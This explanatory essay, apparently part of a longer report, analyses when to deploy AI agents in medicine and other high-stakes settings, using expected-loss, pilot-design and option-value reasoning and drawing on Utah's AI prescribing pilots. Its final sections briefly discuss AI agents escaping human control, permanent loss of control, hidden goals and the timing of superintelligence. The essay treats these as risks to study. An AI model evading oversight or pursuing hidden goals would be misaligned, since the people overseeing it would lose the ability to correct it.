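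Regulators recognised the problem but were slow to measure it. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warned that continuous use of automation could weaken a pilot's ability to recover an aircraft quickly, and encouraged airlines to promote manual flying. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) found that the agency had not checked whether airlines had done so and had no way to tell how often pilots flew by hand. It reported that flights used automation 90 per cent of the time. Only 5 of the 19 simulator training plans the auditors read specifically mentioned monitoring, the skill that pilots now use most.

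Airlines also disagreed about how much pilots should fly manually. PBS reported that two of the nine airlines the auditors visited discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. In Europe, the regulator EASA found policies ranging from using full automation except during take-off and landing to switching it off whenever possible. The current American guidance, the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), covers both manual flying and monitoring but only recommends practices.

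Automation can still be worthwhile despite these losses of skill. The DOT Office of Inspector General credits it with contributing significantly to aviation safety. But its auditors could not say how much skill pilots had lost across the industry, because nobody was routinely measuring it. A hospital can avoid this gap in measurement by testing its pharmacists before it deploys the agent.

### Putting skills into the account

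Losing a skill harms patients only when someone needs it. This happens when the agent fails or the hospital withdraws it, so the expected cost is:

**Probability that staff have to take over × cases they then handle × (their harm rate after relying on the agent − the harm rate of staff still in practice)**

The subtraction matters because staff make errors in any case. If the agent is down for a month, the hospital should count only the errors its pharmacists make because they are out of practice.

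Suppose the agent handles all 100,000 renewals a year and spares 25 patients from harm. Staff who are in practice let through 0.60 harmful prescriptions per thousand, and those who are out of practice let through 0.90. The agent is down for a total of five days a year, and each year there is a 10 per cent chance that the hospital has to withdraw it for six months.

There is also a 5 per cent chance each year of a hidden fault, such as an update that makes the agent misread kidney function. Pharmacists who have kept in practice would notice the fault after it had harmed 40 patients, and those out of practice only after 200. The additional 160 count as harm from skill loss, and the first 40 as harm from the agent's own errors.

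| Event | Chance in a year | Extra patients harmed if it happens | Expected extra patients harmed a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five days of outages | 100% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Six-month withdrawal | 10% | 15 | 1.5 |
| Hidden fault | 5% | 160 | 8.0 |
| Total | | | 9.9 |

Skill loss therefore reduces the number of patients spared from 25 to about 15, mostly because of the hidden fault. An organisation that plans only for outages would miss this fault, because the agent appears to be working normally and nobody knows to take over. If the chance of a hidden fault rose above about 12 per cent a year, deployment would do more harm than good, counting all 200 patients.

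The expected harm grows as trained staff leave. Suppose that after five years, half of the pharmacists have never done renewals alone and would let through 1.50 harmful prescriptions per thousand. The team's average would then be 1.20, and the expected harm from outages and withdrawals would double from 1.9 patients a year to 3.8. An assessment that covers only the first year will leave out this increase.

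Failing to develop supervisory skill counts as a risk of not deploying. If there is a 70 per cent chance that the hospital will adopt an agent later, and inexperience would then harm 10 extra patients, refusing now leads to an expected 7 extra patients harmed. This harm occurs once, whereas the 9.9 recurs every year.

Both estimates need the same discount for weak evidence as any other claim. A rate borrowed from colonoscopy is weak evidence about a pharmacy, so the hospital should measure its own. Every few months, it can give pharmacists a batch of old requests, some with known errors, to check without the agent. Their results with the agent can't replace this test. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people did better with AI help than they later did alone.

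### Comparing the remedies

The simplest remedy is regular practice without the agent. If pharmacists handle 5 per cent of live renewals themselves, the hospital loses 5 per cent of the agent's benefit, or 1.25 patients a year. That is worthwhile if it reduces the 9.9 by more than about 13 per cent. Practising on old requests, like training in a flight simulator, takes staff time but puts no one at risk. It is probably better for rare and dangerous cases, which a pharmacist might not meet in live work for years.

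Rotation gives people longer periods without the agent. If each pharmacist works unaided for one month in twelve, the hospital loses about 2 patients' worth of benefit a year. Newcomers gain most from this, especially if they learn renewals before they start using the agent. But pilots' cognitive skills had declined after four months, so eleven months is a long gap. Working unaided for a week every three months would probably preserve more skill, with about the same loss of benefit.

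A small trial is the only one of these remedies that also helps a hospital that has not yet adopted an agent. Staff can learn how the agent behaves while still doing most renewals themselves. But a good agent rarely fails. With 5,000 renewals a year and a harm rate of 0.35 per thousand, staff would see fewer than two harmful errors a year, which is too few to learn from. If the agent would spare 25 patients a year from harm at full scale, nearly 24 of them would still be harmed in each year of the small trial.

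Because there are too few real failures to test the reviewers, the hospital can insert known mistakes into the agent's output and record how many the reviewers catch and how quickly. A block would stop those orders from reaching the pharmacy. Casner and colleagues used a similar method when they gave pilots false instrument readings. The test works in a small trial or after full deployment, and it measures the reviewers' ability to catch errors, on which most of the 9.9 depends.

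The airlines' experience suggests that staff will not reliably practise working without the agent if the practice is optional. They have little reason to choose the slower method on a busy day, and a manager may discourage it. The hospital needs to put the practice on the rota and include its cost in the original decision. A vendor's estimate that assumes the agent handles every renewal leaves no time for practice.

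## Choosing between refusal, a pilot and full deployment

The usual way to choose between options with uncertain outcomes is to compare their expected losses. For each option, the decision-maker multiplies the harm in every possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds the results. The option with the smallest total is best, unless some of the harm would be catastrophic or irreversible, which requires a stricter rule.

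The example in this section is invented. A hospital group receives 100,000 abnormal test results a year, such as a raised potassium level or a shadow on a scan. Staff should act on every one, but they miss some, which causes 40 serious harms a year. An agent that reads each result, books the follow-up and chases patients who don't reply would cut the harms to 10 a year.

### The break-even probability

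In a normal year, then, the agent spares 30 patients. But a bad update or a broken link to the laboratory could lead it to close thousands of results without anyone acting on them. The group estimates that such a system-wide failure would harm another 300 patients. If p is the probability of a failure in any one year, the expected losses are:

- **Refuse:** 40
- **Deploy:** 10 + 300p

The two are equal when 300p is 30, so p is 10 per cent. This is the break-even probability:

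**Break-even probability = harms prevented in a normal year ÷ extra harms in a failure**

The group doesn't need to know p exactly, only whether it is above or below 10 per cent. If its engineers' estimates run from 1 to 4 per cent, the group can recommend deployment without settling the disagreement. If they run from 5 to 20 per cent, the disagreement affects the recommendation, and the group should pay to find out more about how the agent could fail.

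The break-even probability depends on the same uncertain inputs as the rest of the analysis. If staff cause 25 harms a year, the agent prevents only 15 and the break-even probability falls to 5 per cent. If the estimate of 30 prevented harms comes from a test on past cases, which deserves a weight of about 30 per cent, the group should count only 9, and the break-even probability falls to 3 per cent. With the full 30 prevented harms, a daily check that stops a failure after 60 harms raises the break-even probability to 50 per cent, so an inexpensive way of containing failures may improve the decision more than a better estimate of p.

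*States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, asked at a conference whether 95 per cent accuracy would be good enough for an algorithm that detects sepsis, or 80, or 70, and said that nobody knows. The same comparison helps here, because accuracy alone can't settle the question. An algorithm that catches 80 per cent of sepsis cases could save lives on a ward where staff catch 60 per cent, but lead to more deaths on one where they catch 90.

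### When the agent itself is in doubt

So far the group has assumed that it knows how the agent performs in a normal year, but usually it doesn't. Setting aside the system-wide failure, suppose that with probability q the agent is good and spares 30 patients a year from harm. Otherwise it is bad and harms a net 60 more patients a year than staff would.

The group looks five years ahead and has three options. It can refuse the agent. It can deploy it everywhere now and keep it. Or it can run a one-year pilot on a tenth of the results, which reveals whether the agent is good, and then deploy it for the other four years or drop it. The expected number of patients spared, compared with refusing, is:

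- **Deploy now:** 5 × [30q − 60(1 − q)] = 450q − 300
- **Pilot first:** 0.1 × [30q − 60(1 − q)] + 4 × 30q = 129q − 6

| Probability that the agent is good | Refuse | Deploy now | Pilot first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 291 more harmed | 3 more harmed |
| 50% | 0 | 75 more harmed | 59 spared |
| 80% | 0 | 60 spared | 97 spared |
| 95% | 0 | 128 spared | 117 spared |

The pilot is better than refusal once q passes 6/129, or about 5 per cent. Immediate deployment is better than the pilot only when q passes 294/321, or about 92 per cent. The pilot is the best choice across the wide range in between because piloting a bad agent causes 6 harms, while piloting a good one makes four years of benefit possible. The gain from keeping a choice open until more is known is called option value.

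When q, the probability that the agent is good, is above 92 per cent, the pilot does more harm than it prevents. At 95 per cent, it leads to a net loss of about 11 patients compared with deploying now. If the agent is certain to be good, the loss is 27, or nine-tenths of a year's benefit. A committee may be in this range if it asks for a new pilot of software with a long, well-documented record in similar hospitals. Prolonging a pilot can also do harm. At a q of 80 per cent, a second year leads to a loss of about 23 patients.

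The 92 per cent figure depends on the group being stuck with a bad agent for five years. If full deployment would also show within a year whether the agent was bad, and the group could then withdraw it, deploying now would be worth 210q − 60 and would beat the pilot whenever q was above 67 per cent. A vendor can fairly make this point, but it holds only if monitoring is as careful as in the pilot, the contract lets the hospitals leave, and they still have staff who can do the work.

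Real pilots also produce wrong results. Suppose this one passes three in ten bad agents and fails one in ten good ones. It is then the best choice only when q is between about 41 and 85 per cent. Below that range the group should refuse the agent, and above it the group should deploy without a pilot, unless it can design a better pilot.

### What a clean pilot proves

A tenth of the group's results is 10,000 cases, in which staff would cause 4 serious harms on average, a good agent 1 and a bad agent 10. If the group drops the agent after five or more harms, it will reject a good agent less than 1 per cent of the time and accept a bad one about 3 per cent of the time. Both error rates are low because the good and bad agents differ so much. But an agent that caused 50 harms a year, a quarter more than staff, would pass the same test 44 per cent of the time.

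Many pilots end with no recorded harm. If the true rate of harm is r per case, the chance of n cases without harm is (1 − r)ⁿ. That chance is about 5 per cent when r is 3/n, so n cases without harm give 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 100 cases without harm, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, and after 1,000 it could still be as high as 0.3 per cent.

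The hospital group's agent might cause harms that staff never would, such as booking an invasive test for the wrong patient. Deployment is worthwhile only if it causes fewer of these new harms than the 30 harms it prevents in every 100,000 cases, a rate of 0.03 per cent. By the rule of three, the group needs about 10,000 cases without a new harm to show this, so a year's pilot on a tenth of results is only just large enough. If one new harm occurs, the group needs about 16,000 cases.

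A case should count as free of errors only if someone has checked it. When a shadow on a scan is missed, the patient may not become ill until years after the pilot has ended, so the group should have reviewers look directly for missed results and wrong bookings rather than wait for injuries.

### What pilots miss

The rule of three assumes that cases fail independently. A broken laboratory link affects thousands of cases at once, so 10,000 clean results are weak evidence against such a failure. The group needs to count years of operation instead. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the probability of a system-wide failure is below 10 per cent a year, it would need about 30 years without one. Thirty hospitals running the agent for a year without a failure would provide the same evidence, but only if a single bad update couldn't affect all of them. If the probability were 10 per cent a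 year, the pilot year would still have a 90 per cent chance of passing without a failure.

The group has to find evidence about such failures elsewhere. It can check how often similar software has failed, or cut the laboratory link on a test system and see whether the agent raises an alarm or keeps closing results.

Attackers are also likely to ignore a small pilot, since there is little to steal or disrupt. In Utah, the company Doctronic has been testing an AI system that renews existing prescriptions. After about three months, a status update on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents, but outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found potential vulnerabilities. The office judged that the system's safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. A practitioner also had to authorise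 every request at that stage, so the results couldn't show how safe the system would be alone.

Conditions can also change after the trial, such as when the agent gets a new underlying model, laboratory reports change format, or staff watch the agent less closely. The group can keep the pilot cases as a fixed test, run every new version on them before it goes live, and keep the old version ready to restore. A major update warrants a new pilot because the first pilot's estimate of q no longer applies.

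### Options between refusal and full deployment

The safest way to begin is to let the agent run without acting. It reads live results and records what it would have done, while staff carry on as before. Because it covers every result, the group collects 10,000 cases in just over five weeks, whereas a pilot on a tenth of results would take a year. If the agent is good, waiting those weeks means that about 3 patients come to harm that it would have prevented. Reviewers can concentrate on cases where the agent and staff disagreed, plus a random sample of the rest in case both were wrong. But this test can't show how people respond to the agent, or whether clinics have room for all the follow-ups it would book.

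Next, the agent can propose actions that take effect only after a clinician approves them. At two minutes each, 100,000 approvals a year take about 3,300 hours, or roughly two full-time jobs. That is a small staffing cost if the clinicians really check each action, but the step is nearly worthless if they approve actions without reading them.

A draft law that Utah's AI office posted on 24 November 2026 tries to define the difference. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), meaningful review requires a licensed provider to evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches them, with the authority to change or reject it. The draft lists five arrangements that don't qualify:

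- spot-checking some outputs and leaving the rest;
- reviewing an output that the patient has already received;
- verifying only that the software worked or that the paperwork is in order;
- sending every output automatically unless a clinician steps in;
- giving a clinician too heavy a caseload, or too little time or information, to judge each output.

Some of these checks are still worth having, because a sample can reveal a fault that affects many patients. But the group shouldn't count sampling as a second barrier for every result, since it can't protect a patient whose case nobody looked at.

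The group can also limit the agent's scope. It might start the agent on blood tests that a patient can easily repeat and leave cancer scans to staff. This reduces the harm from each mistake, even if the agent makes just as many. But success with blood tests provides little evidence of how well the agent would handle scans.

The group can use these forms in sequence, giving the agent more freedom at each stage if it meets a standard set in advance. The group should also decide beforehand what would move the agent back a stage. Otherwise people who have spent a year on the project may find reasons to excuse bad results.

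### Utah's acne pilot

In October 2026, Utah began a staged pilot in which an AI system issues new prescriptions. Adults who use the company Nolla Health's app can get acne treatments without visiting a doctor. Its three stages, as ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes them, loosen the oversight as follows:

1. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves every prescription before it goes out.
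2. For about 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself, and a doctor reviews them daily afterwards. (Accounts differ on whether the 500 include the first 100.)
3. After that, doctors review a sample every week.

The system can choose only from preapproved topical treatments, and it doesn't handle severe acne. Patients send photographs of their face and check in weekly, and those who aren't improving go to a clinician, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. Only the first stage involves meaningful review under the draft law's definition.

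If the first 100 prescriptions all turn out to be harmless, the true rate of harm could still be 3 per cent. If the first 600 are harmless, it could still be 0.5 per cent. Samples of this size are large enough to catch a system that often makes mistakes, but too small to detect a harm that affects one patient in a thousand. Checking only a sample of later prescriptions finds rare faults even more slowly. If doctors checked one prescription in 20 and a fault affected one in 200, the system would issue about 4,000 prescriptions, on average, before a doctor looked at a faulty one.

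For mild acne this may be reasonable, since most mistakes would cause skin irritation that stopped when the patient stopped the treatment. The same stages would be far too short for the hospital group's test results. Utah appears to accept this principle, as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* page states that the office requires more evidence where a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo.

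Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases before starting, and the company reports that clinicians agreed with over 96 per cent of the system's recommendations in real cases. Agreement is an incomplete measure of safety, though. At 96 per cent, clinicians would disagree with 400 recommendations in every 10,000. Those could all be preferences between two similar creams, or they could include a few dangerous choices. The reviewers need to grade each disagreement by how much harm it could do.

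Another Utah pilot is a good example of how to test a system before giving it more autonomy. Doctors must review the first 250 psychiatric medicine renewals by Legion Health's AI before they are issued, and agree with more than 98 per cent of them, according to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*. That allows at most four disagreements, so a system whose decisions doctors rejected 4 per cent of the time would have only about a 3 per cent chance of passing. Doctors then review another 1,000 renewals after they are issued.

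Doctronic could originally leave its first phase after 250 prescriptions in total. The state changed this to 250 in each group of medicines, with each group advancing separately. Under the old rule, rarer drugs could have advanced with hardly any evidence about them, on the strength of results from common, easy ones. The hospital group should likewise set a minimum number of cases for each type of test.

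The state office writes that its pilots advance "on evidence, not on schedule", and that a pilot stops advancing if it misses a benchmark. Doctronic's history suggests that the office follows this rule. The company's agreement began in October 2025, and in November 2026 Tanner reported that a practitioner was still authorising every request. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system generally matched doctors' judgment in the first five months, but the sample was small and Doctronic's own doctors supplied the data. The state has begun an independent review.

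Caution of this kind has a downside that Utah can't yet estimate. After three months, the office had no robust evidence on the benefits of Doctronic's system, because it had left most measurements of them to later phases. The office understandably put safety first, but a regulator that doesn't measure benefits can't tell whether another year in the first phase protects patients or harms them. Even a small pilot could provide some evidence. If more people apply than the first stage can take, the state could admit them by lottery and compare them with those who had to wait.

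Doctors have objected to the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) answered a letter about Doctronic signed by 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board. Tanner reports that the board recommended suspending the pilot, arguing that renewing a prescription requires a doctor to reassess the patient. If doctors use renewals to notice changes in a patient's health, a system that only reproduces their yes-or-no decisions loses that check. The pilots partly address this by limiting how many renewals a patient can have before seeing a clinician. The state could measure how often ordinary renewals lead doctors to change a treatment to find out whether that limit is enough.

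### Choosing safeguards and deployment together

The hospital group has treated the 300 harms from a system-wide failure as fixed. In practice it can spend money to reduce the risk, and how much it should spend depends on how widely it deploys the agent. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a firm that makes both choices at once. The firm's profit is

**(θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)] × λαθ − d**

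where α is how widely the firm deploys AI and d is what it spends on security. The AI's capability is θ, the organisation's readiness to use it is μ, and λ measures how much damage a security breach would do. The first two terms are the gain in productivity, which tails off as deployment spreads. The third multiplies the probability of a breach by the damage, and the last subtracts the security budget.

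When λθ is greater than 1, the firm's best level of security spending is α(√(λθ) − 1), so doubling deployment means doubling the security budget. When breaches are costly enough (λ above 1), a better AI system can lead the firm to deploy less. In Choi's illustration for healthcare, with λ and μ both at 2, the best level of deployment falls from 1.50 to 1.00 as capability rises from 0.5 to 2, then rises to 1.68 when capability reaches 5. In retail, where λ is 0.71, the best level of deployment rises throughout.

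Choi scaled λ to the average cost of data breaches in each industry but chose the other values to show how the model works, so the results are not estimates of how much AI a hospital should use. The model's central assumption is that firms give more capable systems access to more data and more freedom to act. If a firm instead limits each system to the data and freedom its task needs, that can make better AI a reason to deploy more.

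The hospital group therefore can't decide whether to deploy the agent until someone specifies what it may do. If the agent can book follow-ups but needs a nurse's confirmation to close a result, a bad update can no longer close thousands of results without a nurse checking them. The group might be right to refuse the agent with one set of permissions and accept it with another.

In the model, a firm's choice can also be wrong for everyone else because the firm ignores their losses. Suppose a breach at a financial company costs outsiders as much as it costs the company. In Choi's illustration, the company chooses a deployment level of 1.84. A regulator that counts the outsiders' losses but can control only deployment would choose 0.26. If it could also set the level of security, it would choose 0.53, about twice as much. A regulator that can't require safeguards therefore has to forbid some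 deployments that would be worthwhile with them.

### Who bears the harm and who gains

An expected total counts every patient's harm equally, so it can fall even when one group of patients is worse off. Suppose 10,000 of the hospital group's results belong to people whose records are split between two computer systems. Staff cause 4 harms among these patients and 36 among everyone else. With the agent, the figures are 7 and 3. The total falls from 40 to 10, but harms to patients with split records rise from 4 to 7.

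The easy remedy here is for staff to keep handling the split records while the agent takes the rest. The total then falls to 7, so protecting the smaller group also saves more people. But the organization might be able to afford the agent only by closing the office that handles the split records by hand. It would then have to decide whether sparing 33 patients justifies harming 3 others, and it can't settle that by comparing expected losses. People who think a fair policy never makes the worst-served patients worse off will reject the plan, while others will point out that rejecting it leaves 30 more people harmed.

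In the five-year example, a pilot beats refusal once q, the chance that the agent is good, reaches 5 per cent, but most of the gain goes to patients in later years. When q is 50 per cent, the pilot's own patients can expect 1.5 more harms than if staff had handled their results, while later patients can expect 60 fewer. The pilot's own patients can expect to benefit only when q is above 67 per cent. Below that, they are taking a risk for the benefit of others, which is a strong reason to ask for their consent first. It is also a reason to run the agent without letting it act until the evidence has raised q, since that exposes nobody to its mistakes.

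Nolla's patients choose to take part, at least in the sense that they sign up and pay $4.99 for a subscription. A patient whose blood test goes to the hospital group's agent may not know the agent exists. The group can tell patients about the agent and let them ask for a person instead. In Utah's clinical pilots, patients can ask for a person at any point without giving a reason. Patients have a real choice only if the alternative is usable, and a three-week wait for a person would push most of them towards the agent.

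Refusing to deploy the agent also raises a problem of consent. Nobody asked the 40 patients harmed each year whether they accepted the staff's error rate, and a patient who would prefer the agent can't have it if the group turns it down. Lack of consent is therefore a reason to inform people and, where possible, let them choose, but it doesn't make refusal the neutral option. Where individual choice is impossible, as with pedestrians who share the road with a robotaxi, a body accountable to the people at risk has to decide for them.

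Those who gain can also compensate those who lose. Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) and Nolla's parent company bars user terms that disclaim liability for physical harm from the system's output. Companies in the state's prescribing pilots must also carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves. But patients have to know that the agent caused the harm before they can claim, and those harmed because it never booked a follow-up may not find out. The group could audit closed results to look for these patients and tell any it finds.

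The gains may also go to people who have little care now. Utah officials justify their pilots by citing long waits, high prices and a shortage of health workers. Even a mediocre prescription may be an improvement for an acne patient who would otherwise have gone untreated, but a dermatologist seeing the same patient might also have noticed a suspicious mole. Nolla's medical adviser suggests that the app will free dermatologists to treat melanoma, but that gain would go to other patients. A regulator should ask who the pilot's patients are and what care they had before, because a fast-growing app could do more good than harm overall while mostly serving people who already had a doctor.

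## Deciding when the harm could be catastrophic or irreversible

Comparing expected losses suits the hospital group because its agent handles 100,000 test results a year, so mistakes happen often enough for the group to count them, and because the group can withdraw a bad agent. The method is much less reliable when one rare disaster accounts for most of the expected harm.

Suppose a company wants an agent to run a regional electricity grid. In a normal year, the agent would prevent 20 deaths from outages. But it might also bring the whole grid down for weeks, which the company thinks would kill 100,000 people. The expected deaths caused and prevented are equal if the chance of such a collapse is 20 in 100,000, or 1 in 5,000, a year.

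One engineer puts the chance of a collapse at 1 in 10,000 a year. At that rate, there are 10 expected deaths a year, and the agent saves a net 10 lives. Another engineer puts the chance at 1 in 1,000, which means 100 expected deaths and a net loss of 80 lives. The two guesses differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and the company has no data to choose between them. By the rule of three, it would need about 15,000 years without a collapse to show that the chance is below the break-even point of 1 in 5,000.

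The expected total also doesn't show how the outcomes would be spread over time. Almost every year would look like a success, until one collapse killed as many people as the agent could save in 5,000 years. The company could redesign the agent after a collapse, but if people permanently lost control of a powerful AI system, they might have no chance to correct the mistake.

### Option value when a choice is permanent

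The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher argued in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that even someone who doesn't mind risk has a reason to delay an irreversible development, such as building over a wilderness, if waiting will bring better information.

An example that leaves out the collapse shows why. The company is planning for two five-year periods. In each period, the agent would save 100 lives if it is good, which has an 80 per cent chance, and cause 300 deaths if it is bad, which has a 20 per cent chance. The expected gain per period is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300, or 20 lives. By the end of the first period, the company will know from other grids' experience which kind of agent it has. But if it deploys now and closes its control rooms, it can't go back.

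| Choice | Lives saved, first period | Lives saved, second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now, permanently | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Wait, then deploy only if the agent is good | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Deploy now, but keep the control rooms and withdraw a bad agent | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Deploying permanently has a positive expected benefit in both periods, but waiting is expected to save twice as many lives. By waiting, the company forgoes saving an expected 20 lives in the first period but avoids a 20 per cent chance of losing 300 in the second, which is an expected loss of 60 lives. Avoiding that loss is the option value of waiting, and waiting is right whenever this value exceeds the benefit given up.

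The last row is better still, so the company should keep its control rooms open unless doing so costs more than the extra 20 lives are worth. LawAI, a legal research institute, recommends a similar approach for governments, which it calls "radical optionality". Governments would adopt policies that preserve their ability to make good decisions about AI later, as long as those policies don't hold back innovation much.

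Waiting has no option value if the company learns nothing from it. The company would face the same gamble five years later, and 20 people would have died in the meantime.

Delay can also cause irreversible harm. Suppose the present grid is failing, so that a good agent would save 400 lives in the first period instead of 100. Deploying now would then save 280 lives on average, and waiting would still save only 80. People who die in the first period can't benefit from what the company learns by the second. Anyone who argues from irreversibility has to count those deaths too. Human extinction is still different, because it would leave nobody to change course, while the survivors of a delay can change their minds.

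### When to plan for the worst case

Another response to unreliable probabilities is to stop using them. The maximin rule compares the worst outcome of each option and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Someone who always followed it would never cross a road. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits the rule to choices that meet four conditions, most of which he takes from John Rawls:

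- The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities.
- They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could lead to outcomes they can't accept.
- The outcomes they are considering are realistic.

The hospital's agent doesn't meet the first condition, because the hospital can estimate error rates. Agents capable enough to escape human control probably meet it. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) points out that analysts can't even list all the disasters such agents might cause, let alone assign each a probability. These agents also meet the third condition, because almost everyone would find a permanent loss of control unacceptable.

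The second condition is harder to meet. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. A healthy person with a comfortable life might give up that prospect to avoid a small risk of extinction, but a patient with an incurable cancer has far more to gain. Refusal must also guarantee an acceptable minimum, and a single company's refusal can't do that if its competitors carry on.

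People disagree most about whether the threat is realistic, and this disagreement comes up again in the debate over slowing AI. Even if the threat is realistic, Gardiner's conditions support a short delay much better than a permanent ban. A few months' delay gives up only a small part of the possible gains, so people with very different hopes for AI could accept it.

### Adopting slowly while learning

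In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a new technology that makes many industries more productive but may turn out to do great damage. Society learns about the danger over time, and some industries that have adopted the technology may be unable to switch back after a disaster. The best policy in their model is a middle course, in which society adopts the technology slowly at first and speeds up as confidence grows.

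Suppose there is an even chance that a technology is dangerous, and that a dangerous one would cause a disaster in one year out of five. After five years without a disaster, the chance that it is dangerous has fallen to about 25 per cent, and wider adoption is easier to justify. But this reasoning works only for dangers that tend to appear early. If a dangerous technology caused a disaster once in 1,000 years, five years without one would leave the chance almost unchanged.

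Acemoglu and Lensman find, counterintuitively, that faster improvement in a technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly if the damage would be large and grow in proportion to the technology's productivity. They also find that firms adopt too fast when they don't bear all the damage.

The case for going slowly weakens if people learn mainly from use. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) contrasts Acemoglu and Lensman's model with work by Joshua Gans, in which learning from adoption generally favours faster adoption. For agents, learning before and after release both matter. Researchers can test an agent for hidden goals without releasing it, but they need real users to discover how people will misuse it.

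### The case that delay costs too much

The economist Charles Jones asks in *The AI Dilemma* (2024) how long society should run an AI that makes people richer but might kill everyone. In his main example, AI raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent annual risk of extinction. Society should stop once people value a year of life at ten times a year's consumption, because the 1 per cent risk then offsets the benefit of 10 per cent growth. Jones starts from a value of about six times a year's consumption.

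How soon it reaches ten depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer, which economists disagree about. Under a common assumption (logarithmic utility), the best policy is to run the AI for 40 years, which makes society about 55 times richer but carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the value falls faster, at a rate many economists also consider reasonable, the best policy is to stop after about four and a half years, with a cumulative risk of about 4 per cent.

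The most serious objection is that the annual risk in this example never falls. The example therefore leaves out the main reason for pausing, which is to give safety researchers time to make the AI less dangerous. Jones also finds that society should accept much more risk if AI lowers death rates as well as raising incomes.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, concentrates on death rates. He compares launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, with a patient's choice of risky surgery for a fatal condition. People alive today can expect another 40 years on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect 1,400. Launching at once, compared with never launching, raises life expectancy if

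**(1 − probability that everyone dies) × 1,400 > 40**

which is true for any probability below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Bostrom then lets safety research reduce the risk while people wait. The table gives the wait that maximises life expectancy in his model.

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls by 1% of itself a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year |
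|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 6.8 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8.1 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

The waits follow from comparing the rate at which people die with the rate at which the risk falls. A life expectancy of 40 years, with a constant death rate, means that 2.5 per cent of people die each year. If the risk is 50 per cent and falls by a tenth of itself a year, a year's wait reduces it by 5 percentage points. In that year, 2.5 per cent of people die and lose their even chance of a very long life, a loss equal to 1.25 points, so waiting is worthwhile. The gain and the loss become equal once the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent, so following this policy would mean accepting that chance of killing everyone.

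The model's constant death rate makes short waits look worse than they are. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 0.8 per cent of the world's population a year, less than a third of the model's rate. The rate will rise as today's population ages, but a lower rate in the early years favours longer waits. Bostrom recognises that if ordinary medicine began to extend lives considerably, waiting decades could be worthwhile.

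A more fundamental objection is that the calculation includes only people already alive. Suppose a trillion more people will be born unless everyone dies first, and each will live 80 years whether or not anyone builds superintelligence. Adding their lives to the comparison between launching now and never launching lowers the acceptable risk from 97 to about 12 per cent. One reply in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is that voters and governments give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. That is true, but it doesn't show that they are right. Bostrom warned when he introduced the online version that the paper leaves out factors needed to judge the best timing overall.

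### Taking computing power from customers

Jones and Bostrom both treat the decision as a choice between speed and safety. Gan's model adds a third use for a laboratory's computing power, serving customers. The laboratory starts with 50 per cent of its computing power going to research that makes AI more capable, 5 per cent to safety research and 45 per cent to customers. At full speed, the laboratory takes 18 months to get from an AI that can automate coding to one that outperforms top experts. In the model, the chance of permanently losing control of AI in that time is 75 per cent.

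Gan then supposes that a regulator lets customers lose 11.5 per cent of the service they would have received over those months. If the laboratory keeps its shares constant, safety research can rise to about 15 per cent of computing power while the customers' share falls to about 35 per cent. The laboratory does better by doing more of the safety research early, because what researchers learn then reduces every later risk. With this approach, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if it starts lower. In both cases the more capable models arrive on the same dates as before.

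Someone who opposes a slowdown therefore can't use speed as a reason to reject more safety research, at least until customers have given up some of their share of computing power. But this kind of caution also does harm. If a hospital can't get enough computing power to run a good prescription agent, more of its patients are harmed.

Taking computing power from capability research sometimes sacrifices less than taking it from customers. It delays the finished AI, which hurts customers only if they could use the computing power freed when research ends. In Gan's main case, taking it from research sacrifices less if customers' share of computing power after completion is below 63.5 per cent, or if research takes more than about 64 per cent from the start. Gan notes that, according to one leading laboratory's 2026 accounts, at least 73 per cent of its spending on computing power went to uses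 other than serving paying customers, which would favour slowing research.

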